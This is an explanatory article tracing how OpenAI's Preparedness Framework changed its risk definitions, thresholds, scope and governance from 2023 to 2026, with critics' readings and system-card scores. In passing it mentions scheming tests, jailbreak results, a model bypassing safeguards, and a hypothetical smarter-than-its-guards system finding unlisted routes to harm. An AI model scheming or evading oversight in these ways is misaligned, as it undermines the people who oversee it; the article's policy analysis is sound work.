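# How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework Changed Its Risk Definitions and Thresholds, 2023 to 2026

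## The first framework of December 2023 and how to compare later wording with it

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for handling the most severe risks from its AI models. It lists a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, sets threshold levels for each, and states what must happen when a model reaches them. OpenAI published the first version as a beta in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The policy is voluntary, and OpenAI applies it itself and can change it.

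The main reason to write such a policy early is that a company has a strong incentive to interpret an ambiguous safety test in its own favour once it has paid to train a new model. Announcing beforehand which results would delay a release leaves the company less room to do this and lets outsiders compare its conduct with its promise. Anthropic, a competitor, had already published such a policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI acknowledged policies of this kind in its framework. The exact wording matters because a small change in how a company describes a threshold can decide whether a model has reached it.

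The documents, by date:

- 26 October 2023: in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), an update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI describes a Preparedness Framework that it is still developing.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes the first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), here "the 2023 version".
- 15 April 2025: Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaces it ("the 2025 version"). OpenAI announces the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).
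- 28 May 2026: OpenAI publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet California and EU law.
- August 2026: OpenAI announces a further rewrite of the Preparedness Framework.

### Who decides

The 2023 version gives the technical work to a Preparedness team, which tests models, watches for new dangers and reports monthly to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG, made up of OpenAI staff from different parts of the company, assesses the strength of the evidence and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the decision. The board of directors receives the paperwork automatically and can reverse a decision.

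SAG only advises leadership, which appoints its members and chair and can make decisions without it. OpenAI wrote that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". The 2025 version kept this process largely unchanged. SAG makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight, according to OpenAI.

OpenAI illustrated the order of steps in the 2023 document with an imaginary case. The Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting OpenAI's models. It now projects that cybersecurity risk will reach the top level within six months, once a new model finishes training, so it asks SAG for a fast-track review. SAG accepts the evidence and the CEO agrees. OpenAI then halts training of that model until it has measures that bring the risk down one level, and it strengthens its security against anyone who would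 now want to steal the model. The board lets the decision stand. Before training continues into the dangerous range, an outside auditor confirms that the measures work, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". OpenAI also included outside audits among the document's general commitments, but left their frequency to SAG, leadership and the board.

### Categories, levels and the two rules

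OpenAI limited the policy to catastrophic risk, which a footnote defines as any risk that could result in "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or lead to "severe harm or death of many individuals". This includes existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, but is not limited to it. The economic figure is fairly concrete, but OpenAI gave no number for "many individuals".

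Within that limit the company tracked four categories:

- cybersecurity, meaning the use of a model to break into or disrupt computer systems
- CBRN, meaning help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats
- persuasion, meaning the power to change what people believe or get them to act on it
- model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and do AI research

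OpenAI described these as a minimal set of "tripwires" and said it had looked for the smallest list that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

Each category has its own scale of four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical. Low means the category is not yet a significant problem, and Critical is the maximum level of concern. OpenAI defined each level and explained why it set the threshold there. In the CBRN category, for instance, Medium and High differ largely in whether a model helps existing experts or anyone with basic training. A rise in one category is enough to trigger the policy's requirements. OpenAI argued that this errs on the side of safety, since capabilities in different fields may not improve at the same rate.

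A model gets two scores in each category. The pre-mitigation score describes the model before OpenAI adds safety measures. For this score, OpenAI committed to testing the "worst known case", including versions it had trained further for the misuse in question. The post-mitigation score describes the model with safety measures in place, such as training it to refuse certain requests or removing dangerous material from its training data. OpenAI planned to test before, during and after training, and also whenever effective compute (roughly, the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled.

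Two rules hang on the post-mitigation score:

1. OpenAI may deploy a model only if it scores Medium or below.
2. OpenAI may develop a model further only if it scores High or below.

The pre-mitigation score triggers separate requirements. At High, OpenAI must harden its security so that nobody can steal the model. At Critical, it needs "dependable evidence" that the model will not start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly instructs it to. The security duty and both rules take effect when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach the level, even if no test has confirmed it. If the development rule halts work on a model, OpenAI may still do work that makes the model safer.

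The 2023 framework allowed OpenAI to release a model with High raw capabilities if safeguards brought its post-mitigation score down to Medium, so it was not the flat ban on High-risk models that people sometimes remember. It is less clear how OpenAI would establish the lower score. The company promised to run the same tests on the model with and without safety measures, which suggests that the score reflects what a determined user could still get out of the safeguarded model. Yet OpenAI also listed "restricting deployment to trusted parties" as a potentially effective mitigation. Limiting access doesn't change a model's abilities, so repeating the same tests would not detect its effect. A post-mitigation score could therefore rest partly on measurement and partly on a judgement about users, and the framework gives no method for combining them.

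OpenAI also called its list of categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. The Preparedness team was to follow outside research and real misuse, and argue for a new category when it found such a danger. OpenAI's illustrative scorecard includes a row for unknown unknowns, with a Low score both before and after mitigation. It is hard to see how anyone would test for that row, so the promise to keep searching matters more than the score.

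The thresholds were provisional too. OpenAI wrote that the study of catastrophic risk from AI was so young that its estimates of where Medium, High and Critical begin were "speculative" and would change with research. Under its procedure for changing them, whoever proposes a change must set out the new wording with the evidence for and against it, SAG assesses the case, and leadership decides. An edit to a threshold therefore does not by itself break a promise made in 2023. OpenAI committed to showing the reasoning to its board and, with redactions, to its staff, but made no such commitment to the public, so outsiders mostly have to infer why a threshold moved by comparing the two texts.

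### First outside readings

Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), who later ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on their safety practices, responded in *OpenAI: Preparedness framework* on the day of publication. He liked the basic design, in which the company commits beforehand to how it will respond to the results of dangerous-capability tests, and he expected to be happy with the finished version. A day later he withdrew most of the praise. He still liked the structure, but he now thought the thresholds for High and Critical were "way too high" in each category. He wrote that a system "could very plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category", and he considered this a fatal flaw in such a document if it was true. He asked for counterarguments and still preferred the framework to nothing.

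The height of a threshold matters this much because, under the two rules, a model below High can be released without any particular safeguard, and training can continue as long as the model is below Critical. In cybersecurity, Stein-Perlman's own example, one of the two routes to Critical was the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in *all* software projects. A model could fall short of that and still do enormous damage.

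The framework partly addresses Stein-Perlman's criticism, because it also barred OpenAI from deploying a High model without mitigations. The public's protection from released models therefore depended much more on where High began than on where Critical did. The rule gave less protection against a dangerous model inside the company, which someone could steal or which could misbehave during training, and which OpenAI could go on developing as long as it stayed at High. Stein-Perlman also noticed that OpenAI defined deployment as release "for external impact", so the deployment rule apparently did not cover the company's own use of a model, whereas Anthropic's policy did cover internal use. He also noted the lack of a safety margin. Anthropic had said that it designed its tests to trigger slightly below the capability level that worried it. OpenAI promised forecasts, but it did not promise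 to treat a model close to High as if it were High.

The other early reading that later discussion kept returning to was *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. He was warmer than Stein-Perlman, saying the document "exceeded expectations", but agreed with him on the main complaint that the Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy seemed too high. He also found High and Critical so close together in several categories that a model might pass quickly from one to the other.

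Mowshowitz objected most sharply to the development rule. A company that stops training only once a model is Critical already has a Critical model. He wanted OpenAI to stop when further training *might* produce such a model, and he did not want mitigations to count at that point, since nobody knows that the training process itself is safe. The forecasting clause partly addresses this, and in OpenAI's hypothetical example the company does halt training months ahead. But it halts only until mitigations are ready. Training may then continue into the range where the model would be Critical without mitigations, which is what he objected to.

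He also pointed out that the deployment rule treats all models rated Medium alike. He thought a model that only just reaches Medium was mostly fine to release, but not one that had merely failed to reach High in OpenAI's internal tests, because users will find abilities that a small team of testers missed. On governance, he argued that the Preparedness team, SAG, leadership and the board should each be able to veto a release. He cited the *Challenger* space shuttle launch, where the engineers could advise against going ahead but could not prevent it. Under OpenAI's arrangement, leadership decides whether to proceed or halt, and both decisions go through the same channel. He concluded that the framework would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit and did not game its metrics.

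Two more outside critics matter for the later history. Steven Adler is a former OpenAI safety researcher, and The Midas Project is a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' public promises.

### Scores in 2024 and early 2025

The 2023 document contained no real scores. OpenAI published those later in system cards, the safety reports it releases with its models. The LessWrong post *GPT-4o system card*, whose writer had earlier complained that OpenAI was not publishing its scorecard, says it was unclear until the day that card came out whether the results would appear there. The levels below, which leave out persuasion, come from OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), *o1 System Card* (2024) and *o3-mini System Card*.

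| Model | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (card of August 2024) | Low | Low (biological threats) | Low |
| o1 (card of December 2024) | Low | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini (early 2025) | Low | Medium | Medium |

The preview version of o1 and the smaller o1-mini had the same levels as o1. OpenAI raised the CBRN level to Medium because, in tests, o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal and non-experts would still lack the hands-on laboratory skills. In autonomy, GPT-4o had managed some steps of the self-replication and adaptation tasks but had not completed a full task in any of 100 attempts. o3-mini was the first model to reach Medium in autonomy, because of its coding and research engineering abilities. It still did poorly on the kind of machine-learning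 research that OpenAI required for High.

SAG uses judgment as well as test results to set these levels. In the o1 card, OpenAI explained that each test serves as an "indicator". When a result reaches or approaches the indicator's threshold, SAG examines the data further and then determines the level. OpenAI also warned in the card that its tests give a lower bound on the risk, since better prompting or more training could bring out behaviour that the testers never saw.

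OpenAI had defined Medium risk in cybersecurity by the help a model gives to attackers, for example by cutting the time they need for key tasks by more than half. It tested GPT-4o on 172 "capture the flag" challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. Given ten tries at each, the model solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. o1 solved 46%, 13% and 13% of a similar set in twelve tries, and stayed at Low. These tests measured what a model can do alone. They did not measure how much faster a human hacker works with its help, although OpenAI's sample scorecard of 2023 had included a trial with human participants. Mowshowitz had guessed in his first reading that GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, was already at Medium in cybersecurity, and it is difficult to say that he was wrong without a measurement of time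 saved.

The difference between Low and Medium had very little formal effect, since both levels allowed release, and the LessWrong writer said the Medium thresholds "don't matter at all". OpenAI did somewhat more than its rules required, however. It reported that it had strengthened its monitoring for CBRN misuse of o1 because of the Medium rating. Scoring models both before and after mitigation mattered less than the design suggests. For o1, SAG set the post-mitigation levels equal to the pre-mitigation ones "to err on the side of caution", so OpenAI claimed no credit for its safeguards and did not need any to release the model.

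None of these models came close to triggering the rules that had worried the first readers. When OpenAI replaced the document in April 2025, it wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. The next two models, o3 and o4-mini, were the first launched under the new version, and they did not reach High in any category either, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*. By OpenAI's own scoring, then, the 2023 rules for High and Critical never applied to any model, so we can compare the wording of the old and new rules but not how they treated the same dangerous model.

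### Three questions for a change of wording

The same change in wording can support two different judgments. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, his review of the 2025 version, Mowshowitz called the new treatment of High-risk models "a rather large retreat on the commitments". A few sentences later he wrote that it was not a functional change, since OpenAI had relied on safeguards to deal with High risk in both versions. Both remarks can be right, because the first is about how firm the promise sounds and the second is about what happens to a model under it. Three questions help separate these issues when comparing versions.

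- Would the same model cross the line sooner or later than before?
- Once a model has crossed it, does OpenAI have to do more or less?
- Does the text leave more to somebody's judgement?

A change loosens the framework if it makes a threshold harder to reach or requires less once a model crosses it, and tightens the framework if it does the opposite. A change that only states a rule more exactly is a clarification. Added discretion needs separate treatment because it is not a loosening in itself, since the people who hold it may use it strictly. Under this framework, though, those people work for OpenAI, which wants to release the model, and outsiders usually cannot see how they reasoned.

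An invented company has this rule: "We do not release a model that solves 50 of our 100 hacking tasks." It replaces the rule with another: "We release a model that solves 30 of our 100 hacking tasks only with safeguards that our safety group considers sufficient." The new rule is tighter for a model that solves 40 tasks, which the company could previously release without safeguards. It is looser for a model that solves 60, because the company can now release that model with safeguards, where before it could not release it at all. The new rule also relies more on judgement. Anyone with the test results could check whether the company kept the old rule, but to check the new one they would also need to know what the safety group considers sufficient. The company could truthfully announce this edit as a lower threshold, even though it loosens the rule for some models.

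Now suppose the company publishes the list of 100 tasks and changes nothing else. This is a clarification, because the same models cross the threshold with the same consequences, but there is less room for dispute.

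## Which releases counted as frontier models

The framework's thresholds affect only the models that OpenAI tests against them, and outsiders learn the results only if OpenAI publishes a system card. In early 2025, OpenAI twice described a new model as "not a frontier model", and the second time it gave this as its reason for not publishing a card. The 2023 and 2025 versions of the framework use the word "frontier" throughout without defining it. *Frontier risk and preparedness*, an OpenAI post from October 2023, roughly describes frontier models as those that "will exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

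By that description, OpenAI's newest and largest model is not a frontier model if an older model performs better. A model that only equals the best existing one does not qualify either, even if that one is dangerous. This makes the description an awkward way to decide which models need a safety test, though it may be fine for describing progress.

### Three releases in early 2025

On 2 February 2025 OpenAI launched deep research for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. The tool searches the web over many steps and writes a report. OpenAI published the *Deep Research System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) on 25 February, the same day it extended the tool to the $20-a-month Plus plan (Willison, 2025).

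OpenAI wrote in the card that it had carried out safety testing, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews before the Pro launch, and had used the time before the wider release for more testing. By this account, only the publication was late. But for three weeks, paying users had a system that nobody outside the company could assess. SAG had rated deep research Medium in all four categories, making it the first OpenAI model to reach Medium in cybersecurity. It also ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI did not release under its own name until April.

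The delay in publishing the system card did not break any rule in the 2023 version of the framework, which mentioned system cards only as an existing OpenAI practice and set no deadline for them. GPT-4o had also been in use for almost three months when OpenAI published its card in August 2024.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, and one sentence in its system card caused a dispute. The original *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) began its section on Preparedness tests by stating that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", though it described the model as OpenAI's largest language model and a more than tenfold improvement on GPT-4's computational efficiency. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI deleted the "not a frontier model" line hours later "for reasons unclear". Interconnects' newsletter post *GPT-4.5* also notes that the line was missing from the updated card in OpenAI's launch announcement.

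In the original card, OpenAI had explained the label by saying that GPT-4.5 added no new frontier capabilities compared with the company's reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most Preparedness tests. Given twelve tries per hacking puzzle, however, GPT-4.5 solved 53% at high-school level and 16% at college level, slightly more than OpenAI had reported for o1 on a similar set. At professional level it solved 2%, against 13% for o1.

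The label did not reduce the testing GPT-4.5 received. OpenAI ran automated Preparedness tests throughout training and again on the launched model, and SAG rated it Medium for CBRN and persuasion and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete alone, had access to an earlier version for seven days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive scheming, placed it between GPT-4o and o1. The deleted sentence did show that OpenAI could call its largest model "not frontier" on the ground that other models were more capable.

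On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions without a system card. A company spokesperson said GPT-4.1 would not get a separate one because it was not a frontier model.

The explanation fits the rough description of 2023, since GPT-4.1 was a cheaper model for software developers and OpenAI was about to release o3. It is less convincing when GPT-4.1 is compared with the models that had received system cards. OpenAI was offering GPT-4.1 as a replacement for GPT-4.5, which it had scheduled for removal, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*. Customers who switched moved from a model with a system card to one without. GPT-4.1 was also clearly better than GPT-4o at coding. It scored 21.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in OpenAI's internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in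 ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. Coding ability had helped raise o3-mini to Medium in autonomy a few months earlier.

CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass security safeguards and allow intentional misuse. This result concerns everyday misuse and comes from a firm that sells such tests, and it does not show that GPT-4.1 was close to a catastrophic threshold. But OpenAI's system cards normally cover everyday misuse too. The GPT-4.5 card reports results on harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), false statements and bias. OpenAI withheld this information for GPT-4.1 by not publishing a card, although these tests apply to any model, whether or not it is at the frontier.

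OpenAI released GPT-4.1 a day before the 2025 version of the framework, so the 2023 version still applied, although CyberScoop described GPT-4.1 as the first model released since OpenAI announced changes to its safety testing. The 2023 deployment rule has no exception for non-frontier models, and a model needs a score to satisfy it. The spokesperson explained why GPT-4.1 had no system card, which the 2023 version did not require, but did not say whether OpenAI had scored the model.

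### The scope clause of April 2025

The 2025 version has a section on which releases it covers, which the 2023 version lacked. OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not already address. (A Safeguards Report is the internal document in which OpenAI sets out the protections for a dangerous capability and the evidence that they work.) Four examples follow:

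- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, such as o1 or o3
- any agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks over many steps, that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI's own staff use
- any significant change in how an existing model is available, such as releasing its weights or letting customers train it further, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply
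- incremental updates or distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

OpenAI added in a footnote that a model it derives from one below the High threshold will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This covers models made by distillation (training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another), fine-tuning or quantization (compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely). The footnote doesn't specify whether "safety measures" means safeguards, tests or both. If it includes tests, OpenAI has to notice a rise in dangerous capability without the tests designed to find one, presumably from ordinary benchmarks and product trials.

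The general rule is similarly hard to apply, because OpenAI has to decide whether a model might plausibly reach a threshold before it requires the Preparedness test that would find out. Listing every frontier model as covered would solve this for the most important releases if OpenAI defined the term, but it gives o1 and o3 as examples instead. Both are reasoning models that were at the top of OpenAI's range when released, so they don't show whether a model like GPT-4.5 counts.

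OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes "the final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This gives SAG more authority over coverage than it has over releases, though leadership can still decide without it. OpenAI did not promise to publish decisions that a model falls outside the framework. It promised to publish Preparedness results for "major deployments" but did not define "major".

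The new text is tighter than the 2023 version in parts. Stein-Perlman had complained that the deployment rule seemed to ignore OpenAI's own use of its models, and the new clause explicitly includes significant internal agents. It also removes most of the doubt about whether a product like deep research is covered, since deep research fits the example of an agentic system even if no one calls it a model. The disclosure promise is another advance, because OpenAI had previously described system cards as a practice, not a commitment. But the promise has no deadline, so OpenAI could again publish a card three weeks after launch without breaking it.

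OpenAI dropped its only numerical trigger for testing, a doubling of effective compute, and did not list the removal in the change log. It now tests every covered model before deployment. It also tests a version during development if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

There is a reasonable case against relying on compute. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities without as much training as before. For example, GPT-4.5 was the company's largest language model, but o3-mini beat it on most of the dangerous-capability tests, so the less capable model would have received more scrutiny under a rule based on size alone.

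But this is more a reason to add triggers than to delete one. In the 2023 version, OpenAI also promised tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough or any other "non-trivial capability change", so size was never the only trigger. An unnecessary test when effective compute doubles takes some staff time and computing, but missing a dangerous capability halfway through training would be much worse. OpenAI doesn't publish its effective compute, so only employees could check the doubling trigger, but it gave them a fixed point at which a test was due even if nobody expected a worrying result.

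### GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 under four definitions

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models to cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new one. The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" instead of "frontier models". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can contest this. The EU duties began to apply in August 2025, so neither law governed GPT-4.5 or GPT-4.1 at launch. The comparison below shows how each text would classify them.

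| Text | What brings a model in | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 version | A score for every deployed model; tests at each doubling of effective compute | Yes | Yes |
| 2025 version | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold, or being a frontier model | Doubtful | Probably not |
| California | More than 10^26 operations | Probably, on an estimate | Unknown |
| EU | More than 10^25 operations (presumption) | Very probably, on an estimate | Unknown |

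GPT-4.5 clearly counted as a frontier model under the 2023 framework, which called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. If efficiency improved more than tenfold over GPT-4, effective compute rose at least that much for the same hardware and training time. A tenfold increase includes three doublings, and OpenAI reported testing the model throughout training.

Under the 2025 version, OpenAI could argue that GPT-4.5 had no plausible chance of reaching High, because it did worse on most tests than models that had stayed below High. It could still be covered as a frontier model, depending on whether "frontier" refers to size or capability. The sentence OpenAI deleted suggests capability, in which case the framework could exclude the company's largest model. SAG might not have decided that way, but nothing in the text prevents it.

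Judging whether GPT-4.5 passed the EU and California compute thresholds relies on guesswork about GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. If that is right, GPT-4 had already passed the EU threshold, and a larger successor very probably did too. GPT-4.5 would have needed five times GPT-4's compute to pass California's threshold. That seems likely for OpenAI's largest model, but the tenfold figure in the system card doesn't settle it, because OpenAI was describing efficiency, not the amount of computation.

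GPT-4.1 is harder to classify. OpenAI disclosed neither its size nor how it was trained, so there is no good basis for estimating its compute. If OpenAI distilled it from a model below the High threshold, it would ordinarily need no further measures under the footnote in the 2025 version. Its gain in coding could still make those measures necessary, but only if someone at OpenAI considered the gain both significant and unexpected.

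OpenAI said the 2025 version offered "clearer operational guidance" on how it evaluates and discloses. The clause does make coverage clearer for internal agents and for changed access to existing models, and it makes coverage stricter for internal agents. But coverage became narrower and more dependent on judgement for ordinary new models that OpenAI considers less capable than its best, which included two of the three disputed releases. On balance, the clause, introduced one day after a dispute about OpenAI's discretion, widened that discretion more than it clarified the rules.

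### Pro versions without cards

A related argument arose over the "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models, which cost more and take longer to answer. In *The current SOTA [state-of-the-art] model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together on 5 March 2026 but published a system card only for Thinking. GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card either. The pair had noticed the gap after they accidentally spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro, instead of the cheaper model they had intended, and got unexpectedly high scores.

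They soon had to correct the post. Other people had already raised the same issue about o3-pro and GPT-5, and the Pro versions were probably not separate models. A commenter explained that the Pro versions seem to use the same underlying model with scaffolding, software that in this case produces several lines of reasoning and picks the best. OpenAI similarly described the Pro version of GPT-5 as a setting that uses parallel computation. On this view, a separate card is unnecessary because tests of the underlying model should already establish that it is safe with any scaffolding.

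Mahajan and his co-author replied that the capability of the whole system is what matters, and that OpenAI itself sells Pro as the more capable one. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI also filters dangerous requests. They strongly suspected that OpenAI had run fewer internal tests on Pro than on Thinking, but they had no evidence about those tests.

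The dispute doesn't really depend on whether Pro is a frontier model, because OpenAI says in the 2025 version that its tests are meant to approximate a model's full capability, using "the highest-capability tier of system settings" and the best available scaffolds. If Pro is a setting of the Thinking model, tests of Thinking should include it. OpenAI ran GPT-5's Pro setting through its biological tests because parallel computation can raise scores and the model was already close to the High threshold. Mahajan and his co-author found no public information showing that OpenAI had done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro.

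## April 2025: new definitions of severe harm, High and Critical

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its definitions of severe harm and of the High and Critical levels, along with its rule for releasing a dangerous model. What happens to a model once the framework covers it depends on these definitions.

OpenAI gave four reasons for the rewrite. First, its models had so far been too weak to cause a catastrophe, but it believed it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science". It would soon have to rely on safeguards, and building those takes more planning across the company than measuring capabilities does. Second, it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. Third, more companies were building frontier models, and OpenAI wanted to share its latest thinking with them. Fourth, it and others had learned from another year of work on such policies.

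The point about safeguards explains most of the new text. Much of the 2025 version covers what to do with a model that OpenAI already considers dangerous, whereas the 2023 version was largely about measuring danger.

### From "many individuals" to "thousands of people"

OpenAI's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk included the death of, or severe harm to, "many individuals." The 2025 version instead uses the term "severe harm," which OpenAI defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or, as in 2023, hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

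The new number mostly clarifies what "many" meant, though it loosens the framework somewhat for harms to hundreds of people. The 2023 definition set "many" beside a sum of hundreds of billions of dollars, so the word probably never meant a few dozen people. But under that wording someone could have argued that a model posed a catastrophic risk if it could help a poisoner kill 300 people, and the new definition rules that argument out. OpenAI acknowledged that it was setting "a high bar" and wrote that its other safety work deals with smaller harms.

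The death toll in the definition of severe harm has little direct effect on any particular model, because OpenAI tests models against capability thresholds. It matters when the company decides which capabilities to set thresholds for. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* separately defines systemic risk for legal purposes.

OpenAI also dropped the statement that its definition includes existential risk. The definition still covers threats to humanity's survival, since these would kill thousands of people. It less clearly covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI systems, which many writers also count as existential. That might not kill anyone, and the harm is difficult to measure in dollars. OpenAI still lists loss of human control among the dangers of AI self-improvement, but no longer mentions anything like it in the general definition.

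### Five criteria for a Tracked Category

In 2023, OpenAI explained its choice of categories mainly by saying that it wanted the smallest set that would cover every catastrophe it could envision. In the 2025 version, OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it based partly on a similar policy from Meta. Here they are, with an illustration of each:

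- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm. Its tests for biological weapons, for example, follow a path of five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. It can measure hacking ability by having a model attack practice targets. Help with nuclear weapons is much harder to test, since the relevant knowledge is classified.
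- **Severe:** At least one plausible scenario reaches the level of harm defined above. A model that writes convincing scam emails would probably fail this criterion, while one that could disable a country's power grid for weeks might meet it.
- **Net new:** Nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, using the tools of about 2021. Some government laboratories could already produce known pathogens then. But the criterion also takes into account who is acting, on what scale and at what cost, so it would be new if someone with a single biology course could do it.
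- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it after the event. An engineered virus qualifies because nobody can recall it. Job losses from automation could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but they would build up over years and governments would have time to respond.

The fixed date in the fourth criterion is useful because if OpenAI compared each model with the tools available just before its release, it could find each increase small while the total kept growing.

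A capability must meet all five criteria to become a Tracked Category, the only kind of category with thresholds. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI considers a capability risk-relevant only if it meets all five. This is slightly too strict, because OpenAI can study a capability that fails a criterion as a Research Category. OpenAI used the criteria to justify removing persuasion from the framework altogether.

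Mowshowitz objected to the whole approach, under which a danger now counts only once somebody has named it and found a way to measure it. He thinks a company that defends itself only against moves it can lay out in detail is "doomed". He accepts that the approach can work for models that do only what people anticipate, but thinks it fails against a system that is smarter or knows more than the people guarding it, because such a system may find a route nobody has listed.

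He also regretted that OpenAI had dropped the "unknown unknowns" category, since it now plans to deal with such dangers only by revising the document once they become known. He wrote that needing more research doesn't make a risk go away. Until OpenAI can measure a risk, he wanted it to make a qualitative judgement and treat a model as High if it suspected the model might be.

There is also a case for the criteria. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the removal of unknown unknowns because the category "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it". A threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. Written criteria also let critics show that a danger OpenAI left out meets all five, whereas in 2023 they had hardly any stated standard to appeal to.

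These are good arguments for having criteria, but they do little to support the one about measurability. The other four describe the danger itself, while measurability depends on how good OpenAI's tests are. Poor tests don't make a danger smaller and, if anything, are a reason to leave a wider safety margin. OpenAI could have kept the criteria and adopted Mowshowitz's qualitative judgement for the dangers it cannot measure, though this would have led to more disputes about whether a model had reached a threshold.

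Mowshowitz was less critical of the last criterion, although he had attacked Meta for proposing it. He agreed that being able to repair a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave that harm out.

### High and Critical become levels of capability

OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This is mostly true, since OpenAI could release a model at either level without first reducing its risk. But OpenAI had reported monitoring o1 more strictly because of its Medium rating, and safeguards had to bring a more dangerous model down to Medium before release.

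Mowshowitz was sorry to lose the lower levels because they let people place a model on a scale. He had rated GPT-4-Turbo at about 2.1 in cybersecurity, where 1 was Low and 4 was Critical. With only High and Critical left, a model far below High gets the same label as one just short of it, and readers have to compare test results to tell them apart.

OpenAI also gave the two remaining levels general definitions. The 2023 version had defined High only within each category. The 2025 version defines High capabilities as those that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical capabilities as those that could well create a "qualitatively new threat vector". Roughly, a High model lets more people cause severe harm that a few can already cause, and a Critical model makes an unprecedented attack possible.

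More importantly, the levels now measure capability instead of risk. In 2023, OpenAI scored each model's risk before and after adding safeguards. It now tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, and safeguards no longer affect the level. OpenAI explained that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability".

As a result, a released model can carry a rating that the 2023 rules would have prohibited. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, as Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The rating describes what those customers can do with the model, not how likely a disaster is with the access controls in place.

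### One dangerous model under both release rules

Suppose OpenAI trains a model that, without safeguards, could guide someone with basic biology training through making a known pathogen. This capability is High under both versions of the framework. Suppose OpenAI then trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a monitor that blocks dangerous answers, and gives full access only to vetted laboratories.

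| Step | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Result without safeguards | High pre-mitigation risk | High capability |
| Protection against theft | Hardened security | Security controls that meet the High standard |
| Check on the safeguards | The same tests again, on the safeguarded model | An assessment of each safeguard against the ways the harm could happen |
| Condition for release | Post-mitigation risk of Medium or below | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
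| Final decision | Leadership, with advice from SAG | Leadership, with advice from SAG |
| Level at release | Medium | High |

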